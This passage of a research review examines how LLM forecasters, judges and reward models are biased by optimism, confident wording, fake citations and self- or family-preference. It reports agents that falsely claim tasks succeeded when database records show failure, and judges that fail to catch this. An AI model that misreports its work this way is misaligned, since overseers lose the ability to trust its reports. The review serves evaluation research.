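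Some models lean towards answering "no" rather than "yes". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tried almost 38,000 question variations and found that models leaned towards "No" in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. Neither study tested forecasting.

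Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) test something closer to forecasting in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They asked six models whether particular scientific advances would happen by a given date, and mixed real advances with altered versions that didn't happen. A model that always answers yes gets the real ones right and the altered ones wrong. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 tended to answer yes, most of the others tended to answer no, and all six were close to chance. The two yes-leaning models also score high on *OptimismBench*, at +10.0 and +13.1, as expected if Skew measures yes-bias, though this is only two models.

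The same study also asked the models to predict when an advance would appear. All six were too late, by a median of four months for Llama 3.3 and more than two years for GPT-4o. Even an unbiased forecaster would have shown some of this apparent pessimism, because Wu and colleagues only had dates for advances published by March 2026, which left out any that took longer.

### Forecasts with known outcomes

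The direct way to detect optimism is to compare forecasts with what happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three models 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked each for a single probability, without reasoning. The signed error on a question is p − o, where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Unlike an ordinary accuracy score, it shows whether the forecast was too high or too low. The averages were +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude Sonnet and +0.140 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so all three models gave probabilities that were too high on average.

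Spiro collected these forecasts retrospectively, in 2025, for questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025, and flagged 27% of the questions because the models had probably seen the answers in training. Spiro argues that this exposure makes the estimates conservative, since a model that remembers the answer has hardly any error. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are 2024 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

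The bigger difficulty is that a "yes" can be a bad outcome, since Metaculus asks about wars and epidemics as well as inventions. A simulator with the same error would overstate both the chance that the tenant's landlord repairs the boiler and the chance of an eviction. It would understate the chance that the landlord does nothing.

Separating the two biases requires sorting the questions by whether a yes would be welcome. Let w be the average signed error on questions where it would be, and u the average where it would not. Then

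yes-bias = (w + u)/2

optimism = (w − u)/2.

A model whose probabilities are 0.1 too high for both welcome and unwelcome events has a yes-bias and no optimism. If its probabilities are 0.1 too high for welcome events and 0.1 too low for unwelcome ones, it has optimism and no yes-bias. Spiro sorts the questions by topic, but not by whether the event is welcome. The error was largest for technology (+0.249), where many of the events might be welcome, but that category contained only 24 questions.

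*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for people. On the prediction market Manifold, users can bet play money on questions that a user has asked about their own life, such as "Will I go to the gym three times this week?" In 6,150 of these markets, the final price implied an average 49.4% chance of yes, but the answer was yes 45.0% of the time. Markets about outside events were off by only 0.9 points. Markets about outcomes the person wouldn't want, such as a relapse or an illness, were not overpriced. By the formula above, an error of 4 points on welcome outcomes and none on unwelcome ones would be half optimism and half yes-bias.

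Chen and colleagues offer an explanation that could also apply to simulators. A stranger betting on someone's gym visits knows the goal from the question but little about the person's habits. Laboratory studies find that people who focus on a plan and neglect past experience become optimistic. Similarly, a consequence simulator often gets a description of the situation and the plan but no record of how similar plans turned out. The Manifold questions closely resemble the exercise scenario in *OptimismBench*, and their answers are known. Researchers could measure language models' optimism directly by asking them these questions in both positive and negative form.

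There is strong evidence that AI agents are optimistic when they predict their own success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. A yes-bias of the size in the table above can't explain a gap that large. There is much less evidence of optimism when newer models forecast other people's affairs. In an older test, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4o an optimism score of 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it compared the model's choices between paired management scenarios, not with real results.

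*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the two that *OptimismBench* calls pessimistic, on 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. It reports Brier scores, which are the average squared error of the forecasts. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. On recent questions Opus scored 0.192 and Sonnet 0.189, only slightly better than the score of about 0.22 from giving every question the same average probability.

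Squaring removes the sign of each error, so we can't tell from these scores whether the pessimistic label is right. Li, Li and Cong put the calibration part of Opus's squared error at 0.012, so its average signed error can't exceed the square root of that, about 0.11 in either direction. Opus could therefore be mildly pessimistic, or as optimistic as Claude was in Spiro's study. Subtracting each outcome from its forecast and averaging the results would show the direction of the error on these questions.

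### From a probability to a story

In all of these studies, models give a number or a verdict, whereas a consequence simulator usually writes an account of what happens next. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compares the two formats. Twelve models forecast 464 Metaculus questions using news summaries. They answered once directly and once by writing a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the answer on the day it became known.

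Most models did worse with the script. On the main set of 334 questions, o3's Brier score rose from 0.135 to 0.199. On the other 130, it rose from 0.138 to 0.154, a difference close to the margin of error. When asked directly, models tended to be overconfident about events they considered likely, but in scripts the two Claude Sonnet models were underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. The script prompt also described the two forecasters as never wrong, so the story format may not be the only cause of these differences.

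Lu's scripts still ended in a probability, but a simulated outcome normally doesn't. Suppose a simulator, if asked, would give a 60% chance that a landlord repairs the boiler when the tenant withholds rent. If it always writes the most likely ending, the landlord repairs the boiler in every story, and a judge reading those stories will think that withholding rent never fails. Even if the simulator does well on probability questions, the developer can find this problem only by running the same case many times and comparing how often each ending occurs with real cases.

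A simulator writing a story also makes up details, and each one becomes part of the text from which it predicts what comes next. These details may shift its estimates, much as the sentence that the researchers wrote in *OptimismBench* moved estimates by 13 to 15 points. For example, once the simulator has written that the landlord is short of money, a quick repair may look much more likely than it did from the facts of the case.

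## Changing how advice is worded while keeping its content

Nearly all experiments that reword an answer without changing its claims use judges rather than simulators. A good experiment includes a plain version of each answer, such as "Withhold the rent". Without it, if a judge rates "Withhold the rent, this will definitely work" above "You could perhaps withhold the rent", the experiment can't show whether the judge rewarded the confidence or penalized the hedge.

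### Hedged, plain and strengthened answers

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, built a test called EMBER, part of which changes only how confident an answer sounds. It uses 2,000 answers to factual questions from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which people had already marked as right or wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, once with a *strengthener* such as "I am confident that" and once with a *weakener* such as "I'm not sure, but". People then checked the rewrites. Five language models, all now old, served as judges. They received the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and judged whether that version was correct.

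The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted. The figures for wrong answers are 100 minus the accuracy that Lee and colleagues report.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, strengthened | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, strengthened | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 38.4 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 26.3 | 23.8 |
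| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 11.4 |

Four of the five judges accepted fewer answers when a hedge was present, whether the answer was right or wrong. GPT-4o rejected an extra 19% of the right answers, even though it had the reference answer. It may have mistaken some hedges for refusals, since one of them began "I cannot provide a definitive answer". GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more answers of both kinds when they were hedged.

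No judge accepted more right answers with a strengthener than without one, and four accepted fewer wrong ones. Some of these differences are tiny. GPT-4o's drop of 1.2 percentage points, for example, is about two of the 156 wrong answers. But the results give no sign that judges reward confident phrases.

In a second part of EMBER, the judge chose between a right and a wrong response to each of 823 instructions. Llama-3-8B penalized both hedges and strengtheners, but it penalized hedges much more. With both responses plain, it chose correctly 77.0% of the time, and adding a strengthener to the right response cut that to 67.4%. It scored 89.4% when the right response had a strengthener and the wrong one a hedge, and 52.2% when the hedge and strengthener were swapped. Those last two figures alone could easily be mistaken for a preference for confident wording. GPT-4o showed the same pattern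 with smaller numbers.

The wording hardly affected human judges. Nine annotators, three for each version, marked a sample of 100 answers with 87.3% accuracy for the plain and strengthened versions and 87.0% for the hedged one. Among model judges, the penalty for hedging can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Llama-3-70B ranked GPT-4o's responses above those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% once GPT-4o's responses contained hedges.

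### Tone and fluency in newer tests

Reward models, which supply the score during training, also tend to score hedged answers lower. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. All the models tested also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Developers should want the opposite, because a hedge at least warns the reader. An assistant trained on such scores will probably learn to give wrong answers without hedging.

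There is some evidence that judges reward confidence itself, though it comes from small models. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had one model write two summaries with the same content and made one more assertive. The judges, five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, became 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to choose the assertive summary. When the prompt told them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the shift grew to between 8 and 14 points. It almost vanished when the judges had to write notes with supporting quotations before scoring. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the smaller shifts may be noise.

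This result need not contradict EMBER, because a confident tone throughout a summary is different from an inserted phrase. Some of EMBER's insertions also read oddly, such as "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". A judge could dislike that sentence and still be impressed by a summary that sounds confident throughout.

Confident wording seems to have little effect on larger current models. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired wrong answers in emphatic language with right answers in hesitant language. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. The test had no neutrally worded version, so the remaining errors could come from a reward for confidence, a penalty on hedging or a lack of knowledge. The test may also be easier than it sounds, because the hesitant answer in the paper's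 own example, that "nothing in particular happens" to hair and fingernails after death, contains no hedge.

Fluency and length are harder to separate from quality. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept an image, a question and an answer fixed and varied only the explanation. An ordinary plausible explanation shifted verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did. Adding harmless padding is a cruder test. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the resulting bias at 0.547 in a judge with 1.7 billion parameters and about 0.13 in stronger ones.

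The newest judge models seem to penalize padded answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Padding the better of two answers lowered the median accuracy from 0.97 to 0.85, while padding the worse one made almost no difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo, tested for comparison, rewarded padding.

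They found a much larger effect for emotional language. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, median accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.30. But both answers in each pair were factually correct, and one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. An angry rewrite might well remove that advantage, in which case the judge was right to change its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues say that only rewrites with equal clarity could settle whether it was right.

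### Fake citations and false experts

Older models tended to trust citations. Lukassen and colleagues added invented books, web addresses and quotations to one answer in each of 150 pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.47 when the citation was on the worse answer, and rose to 0.65 when it was on the better one. The five current judges did the opposite:

| Position of the fake citation | Median accuracy of the 2026 judges |
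|---|---|
| No citation | 0.67 |
| On the worse answer | 0.89 |
| On the better answer | 0.31 |

The judges were avoiding whichever answer had the citation, so a test that put citations only on worse answers would have made them look very good at picking the better answer. Avoiding the citations may be sensible, since some were absurd. One credited an interview with Nelson Mandela for the claim that the last step in a bird's development is to leave the nest. Lukassen and colleagues did not test real citations, so their result can't show whether judges avoid citations in general or only bad ones.

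Yin and colleagues seem to have found that recent models still favor answers that sound authoritative. The researchers added fabricated academic support to wrong answers and worded right answers casually. Claude Opus 4.6 then chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 only 51.0%, which is about chance. A warning about authority bias raised the three figures to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%.

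The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Lukassen and colleagues appended a citation in brackets, whereas Yin and colleagues made it part of the sentence, as in "Sokolov et al. documented that phones die if charged past 100%". Yin and colleagues also altered both answers at once. One of their right answers ended "not totally sure though", so the judges may have been penalising doubt as much as trusting citations. The warning doesn't help to separate these two effects, because it told judges both to ignore citations and not to mark down an answer for sounding unsure.

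Citations can also affect what a model writes, which is closer to a simulator's job. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) paired both true and false claims with both real and invented citations in 220,564 prompts. Any citation raised the rate of hallucination (made-up or false content) in the seven models' responses. The journal's prestige made almost no difference. The models were relatively steady on legal claims, which is mildly reassuring for the tenant.

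A false expert opinion can mislead even a judge that has checked the facts. In a single example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges inspected a database and both confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows as instructed. One judge had also read a false note from an "expert" who had screened the work beforehand, and that judge deferred to the note and failed the agent.

### When an agent wrongly reports success

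These judges all rated answers. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) comes closer to measuring outcomes by comparing what AI agents claimed to have done with what a database recorded. The main data are 9,876 runs of *tau2-bench*, which simulates customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. A run failed if the system's final state differed from the one the task required, which happened in 1,730 runs. Advani then searched the agent's closing message for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to", and counted a *false success* when an agent claimed completion in a failed run. Human labels for 200 cases matched this sorting 91.5% of the time.

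The 616 false successes made up 36% of failures and about 6% of all runs. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 45% to 48% in the airline and retail tasks but 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could also check the system. Advani treats the benefit of a second observer as a hypothesis because only one domain had one.

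On *AppWorld*, where agents operate personal apps and record their own success or failure in a database, the share was 75.8%. That figure covers older models such as GPT-4o. It excludes agents that stopped without reporting a result and designs that always report success.

Five judges then read about 300 of the tau2-bench runs. Advani scored each judge by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64. Three judges that Advani examined more closely gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower to runs with confident closing language than to runs in which the agent admitted a problem.

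Advani concludes that the judges relied on the confident closing. This can only be part of the explanation, because deleting the closing message barely helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 0.58 to 0.64, while DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. In a further test, GPT-4o rewrote honest admissions of failure as confident reports of success, and two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. But rewriting "I'm unable to process this refund" as "Your refund has been processed" changed the claim as well as the tone.

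The AppWorld judges saw only the list of commands that the agent had sent to the apps, with no closing message. According to Advani, they treated longer and more complex lists as a sign of completion. The best score was 0.54, which is hard to interpret because every run in that comparison had failed. A perfect judge would have marked them all as failures and scored 0.5.

### What wording should do to a forecast

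A judge may be right that padded or angry advice is worse in quality and still expect it to lead to the same outcome, so the judge's preference doesn't show what outcome they predict.

Tone can't change how the landlord reacts to unpaid rent, but it can change whether the tenant stops paying. Let c be the chance that a person follows the advice, f the chance of a good outcome if they do, and n the chance if they don't. The overall chance of a good outcome is

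P = c·f + (1 − c)·n.

Suppose the advice is bad, with f = 40% and n = 50%. If half of tenants follow a plain version, P is 45%. If a confident version persuades 80% of them, P falls to 42%. If the simulator forecasts 50% for the confident version, its forecast is 8 points too optimistic and has moved in the wrong direction.

Misjudging compliance alone can't explain the simulator's mistake. With f and n at their true values, it would forecast above 45% only if it expected fewer than half of tenants to follow the confident advice. If it expects 80% to follow the advice and has n right, a forecast of 50% means it now puts f at 50%, so the confident wording has made the bad advice seem 10 points more likely to work.

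When the advice is good, the forecast should rise. If f is 60% and n is still 50%, the same increase in compliance takes P from 55% to 58%. In general, the change in the forecast should equal the change in compliance times (f − n). This assumes that the people persuaded by the confident wording would do as well as everyone else and that they carry out the advice in the same way. A hedge might break the second assumption by prompting a tenant to check the local rules before withholding anything.

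None of the studies above used this test on a consequence simulator. The easiest version needs no data about real people. A researcher gives the simulator the facts of the case, a recommendation and a statement that the tenant followed it. The recommendation's content stays the same, but its wording is plain, confident, hedged or backed by false citations. The forecast should be the same for every wording. Running each prompt twice would show how much the forecast varies by chance, which is how Lukassen and colleagues separated bias from inconsistency. A person or a model from another family should write the recommendations, in case the simulator favours its own style.

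Confident advice is only weak evidence that the adviser knows something, at least when the adviser is a language model. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured how often seven models were right when they used particular phrases. The phrases' reliability rankings on different datasets had an average correlation of only 0.21. In the proposed test, the tone carries no information, because the researcher chooses it.

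The harder version leaves the person's decision open, so it needs real figures for compliance and for both success rates. These could be collected safely in a shop like the one in Liang and colleagues' experiment. Real people would receive plain or confident recommendations at random, and the product table would show how each purchase turned out. Simulated customers would be a poor substitute because they may comply too readily. Some of the recommendations would also have to be bad. A simulator that raises its forecast whenever advice sounds confident will be right to do so when the advice is good, so its forecast will move in the wrong direction only when the advice is bad.

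## Whether models favour text from their own family

The wording of an answer also depends on which model wrote it. Besides the family preference described earlier, a judge can show *self-preference*, which means scoring its own text higher than it deserves. To measure either bias, researchers need to know what score the text deserves, and they have tried several ways to determine this.

### Why raw win rates mislead

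The simplest measure is how often a judge picks its own answer over a rival's. But a strong model often writes the better answer, and then it is right to pick it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express the rate at which a judge picks its own answer as

w = E[σ(δ + b)],

where δ is the true difference in quality between its answer and the rival's, b is its bias towards its own answer, σ converts the sum into a probability, and E averages over all the questions. A high w can come from either δ or b. An unbiased judge would pick the same answer at the rate E[σ(δ)], so Chen and colleagues subtract this from w and treat the remainder as self-preference. To estimate the unbiased rate, they use the majority verdict of three models from other developers. In a check on 100 answer pairs, this verdict agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

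One of their comparisons shows why the subtraction matters. The three outside models picked the answers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B over those of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B 54.5% of the time. Qwen picked its own answers 52.3% of the time, and Llama picked Qwen's 50.0% of the time. Measured against the outside models, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama favoured its own answers by 4.5 points. If Qwen's judgements had been compared only with Llama's, Qwen would have looked slightly biased towards itself.

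Even with outside labels, a model that is bad at judging can seem to favour its own text. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, had a self-preference score of 41.7 points, against 2.1 for the 14-billion version. A small model that wrote the better answer only 5% of the time and judged at random would pick its own answer half the time and score 45 points without favouring either answer.

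### Guessing that looks like self-preference

In mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests, a program can check which answer is right without relying on a panel's opinion. Researchers can then measure how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer over a rival's right one. However, the judge finds these questions difficult, so it may be guessing.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the correct answer as the alternative. They counted as self-preference only the extra votes the judge gave its own wrong answer compared with the other model's. They applied the same control to open-ended tasks, using other models' verdicts to decide which answer was worse. The table gives some of their results, in percentage points.

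| Judge | Task | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4 | +23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Open-ended instructions | 43.5 | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1 | +20.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Mathematics | 42.7 | +1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 32.9 | −4.7 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2 | −22.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. About half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant bias. The news summaries came from a 2024 experiment that had found self-preference in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. With the control, both models were less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones.

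The average reduction in mathematics was 98.8%, but this makes the bias look rarer than it is, because judges that underrate their own answers offset judges that overrate them. The two largest Qwen models still had excesses of 12 and 20 points, although each figure is based on fewer than 25 questions. Larger models generally kept more of the bias, whereas the uncorrected scores in *Beyond the Surface* suggest the opposite.

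The control also can't rule out family preference, because a replacement answer only has to be wrong and so can come from a model in the judge's own family. If the judge favours models from its own family, subtracting its votes for their answers removes some of the effect that would worry a developer whose simulator and assistant are from the same family.

### Estimates for each family

A regression can estimate the two preferences separately. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models, had three trained people rate each answer, and then had the same nine models act as judges. Leaving out some constants, they fitted

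judge's score = δ + β·(human score) + γ·(own text) + λ·(relative's text).

δ accounts for a judge's general leniency, and β measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. "Own text" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ measures self-preference. Similarly, λ measures the bonus for text by another model in the family.

The GPT and Claude judges favoured text from their own family, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured text they had written themselves, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own text. The biases were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also about 0.02 apart, so a bias of that size could reverse their ranking.

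Some of this apparent bias may be real differences in quality that the human ratings didn't capture. Those ratings were noisy, and the regression would count any part of a strong model's advantage missing from them as bias. This could explain why strong judges seemed to favour themselves and a weak one didn't. It explains family preference less well, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised the scores of the much older Claude v2. The results were similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with ratings by models from other families.

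Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a way to measure family preference without knowing the quality of any answer. Judges from four families compared answers from all four, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments. No judge rated its own text. If P is the share of support that judge family j gives to answers from family c, then

P = 0.5 + b + γ,

where b is the general strength of family c's answers and γ is the extra support from this particular judge. Comparing how one judge treats its own family and the others gives (4/3)(b + γ), which mixes bias with quality. Comparing how different judges treat the same family's answers gives (4/3)γ, because b is the same for all of them.

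| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from other judges | Family preference (points) | Misleading same-judge figure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |

In the last column, Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. With the correct comparison, all four families favour their own text, by an average of 6.7 points.

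That estimate barely changed when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human verdicts, though their two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. It may be too low, because the judges reversed 55% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places, and the analysis counted those pairs as ties. It also depends on which models are used as judges, since the average fell to 3.7 points when Qwen was removed from the panel. All the models date from 2024.

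Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, tested 12 models that write and rate image captions. All 12 favoured their own captions. Four models built on Qwen favoured each other in 9 of 12 pairings, and LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors. In medicine, every judge in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The paper's figure for family preference includes the judge's own text, so it can't isolate a preference for other models in the family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that frontier judges were lenient towards their own families.

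### Recognising one's own text

One proposed cause of this bias is that judges recognise their own writing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that judges better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. If recognition causes the bias, naming the author should strengthen it, and naming the wrong author should redirect it.

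Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, put false names on models' plans for defending computer networks. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each chose a set of security measures within a budget, then rated all the plans from 1 to 6 by how much they would reduce the risk of a successful attack. In one version, ChatGPT's plan carried Claude's name, Claude's carried Gemini's, Gemini's carried Grok's and Grok's carried ChatGPT's. Malacaria and Zhang compared each model's rating of the plan carrying its own name with its rating of the same plan with no name.

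The average change in rating was zero. ChatGPT raised its rating by 0.33 and Claude by 0.11, while Gemini lowered its rating by 0.26 and Grok by 0.19. With 27 comparisons per judge and no confidence intervals, these differences could be chance or real biases that cancel out. The judges did respond to other labels. Calling a deliberately poor plan "optimal" raised its average rating from 1.76 to 3.44.

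Chae and colleagues did find that authorship labels affected ratings. They asked ten recent models to rate selections of story ideas, labelled either as "your own selection" or as another language model's work. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the selection. Real model names can also affect evaluations, because judges may associate them with quality. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference for text rose from 11% to 51% when the text was labelled as Claude's.

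A judge can respond to a label without being able to recognise unlabelled text, so these experiments don't show that recognition causes the bias in ordinary use. The medical study is evidence against that explanation, because revealing the authors' identities reduced self-preference by about 8%. If recognition caused the bias, revealing them should have increased it.

### Likely text, style and shared training data

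Another explanation is that judges favour text they can easily predict. Researchers measure this with *perplexity*, which is low when a model gives a high probability to each successive token. A model's own text naturally has low perplexity for that model, and text from related models tends to as well, so a judge could favour either without recognising its source.

Awuni and colleagues measured how well each judge could predict the first 400 characters of every answer. Typical token probabilities were about 50% for answers from the judge's own family and 25% for the rest. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained significant. This makes predictability the best supported of the proposed causes, but the result is only a correlation. Good answers may also be easier to predict, and related models may assign high probability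 to the same claims because they learned them from the same text.

Chen and colleagues tested style more directly by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. With an "attractive" style, self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70-billion-parameter version. With a humorous style, it fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.0 to 1.2 for the 72-billion-parameter version. Rewriting removed about 30% to 60% of the measured bias. But it would also have changed how predictable the answers were (their perplexity), so the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of style. Awuni and colleagues found that a general measure of similarity in style and meaning didn't predict family preference, but that measure doesn't capture details such as lists and hedging.

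Shared training data also seems to matter. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen base model on the same conversations. The resulting models had self-preference scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' own chat versions. Chen and colleagues describe this as reducing the bias, but the two models may simply have come to write alike, in which case each judge would favour the other's text about as much as its own.

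If so, family preference can extend to models from different companies. Koyama and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 favoured each other's captions. They suggest overlapping training data as one possible reason, though neither developer discloses enough to check. A GPT judge might likewise favour an assistant like Olmo 3, which learned partly from GPT models' answers.

### Attempts to remove the bias

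Asking a judge to be fair doesn't seem to help much. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B as it compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. A reminder about self-preference corrected none of the votes in which Llama had wrongly picked its own summary. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, asking judges to reason before voting had inconsistent effects and sometimes made Qwen models more biased.

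Barzdukas and colleagues had more success with *steering vectors*, fixed sets of numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Three of their four vectors reversed 97% of the wrong votes, but they also reversed between 47% and 93% of the votes in which Llama had rightly picked its own summary. Two of the three did not change most of its votes for GPT-3.5, so they seem largely to have made Llama vote against its own summaries. Further training on examples corrected only 49% of the wrong votes, but it reversed just 11% of the justified votes for Llama's own summaries.

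Combining judges from different developers worked better in the captioning study. InternVL2.5 had the strongest self-preference, at 3.03 on Koyama and colleagues' standardised scale. A weighted combination of five judges, including InternVL2.5, scored 0.34 on the same captions and agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did. The combination needs five model calls for each rating.

### What carries over to a simulator

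Output-blind simulation should remove the part of family preference that comes from wording, but it may not remove all of the preference these studies measured. Related models often make the same claims, and a judge that makes the same error as a related model will mark that model's wrong answer as right. Some of the measured preference could therefore come from content, including the bias that remained after restyling. This would fit with the finding that judges favour models whose errors resemble their own.

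Hiding the text also leaves the policy's choice of action visible, and that choice can identify the model. In the story experiment, each model picked 20 ideas from the same list of 200, so the wording didn't differ. A simple classifier still matched 51% of the selections to the correct model out of ten. Without labels, though, the judges showed no average preference for their own selections once Chae and colleagues had controlled for quality and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. This suggests that judges don't favour a choice just because it is familiar, at least on average and for story ideas.

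The developer must also be careful about which system describes the action to the simulator. If the policy summarises its own advice, the summary reintroduces the policy's style. A fixed template, such as "the tenant stops paying rent on 1 March", avoids this.

If a model gives all text from its own family an equal bonus, the bonus cancels out when both answers come from the same policy, but it matters when a developer compares its assistant with a competitor's. A preference for predictable text doesn't cancel out even within the same policy, because one answer may be more typical of the family than the other. Training would then favour the more typical answer.

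Nearly all the evidence concerns quality scores. The measures closest to forecasts are Malacaria and Zhang's ratings of risk reduction and a further test by Chae and colleagues, in which judges rated research proposals. The "own" label raised the proposals' overall scores, had no significant effect on their scores for expected effectiveness, and slightly lowered their scores for feasibility. Both experiments changed the labels rather than the text, and neither checked the ratings against real results. None of the studies described here tested whether a simulator predicts more favourable outcomes when the advice it reads comes from its own family.

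The rewording test proposed in the previous section could settle whether a simulator favours text from its own family if the policy, a related model and an unrelated model each worded the same recommendation. Nobody would need to decide which text is better. A simulator that passed the test could still share the policy's false beliefs about tenancy law.

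## How often different models make the same mistake

A developer who wants a simulator without the assistant's false beliefs needs to know how often different models make the same mistakes. Researchers study this by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers.

### Two measures of shared mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. A question with four options has three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time.

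Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used all the questions. Their measure is

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the observed rate of agreement and c_exp is the rate expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Models give each option a probability, so c_obs is the chance that both would pick the same option if each drew one according to its own probabilities. For c_exp, each model gets its average probability of choosing the right option, and the rest is spread evenly over the wrong ones. A κ_p of 0 means that the models agree only as much as their accuracy implies.

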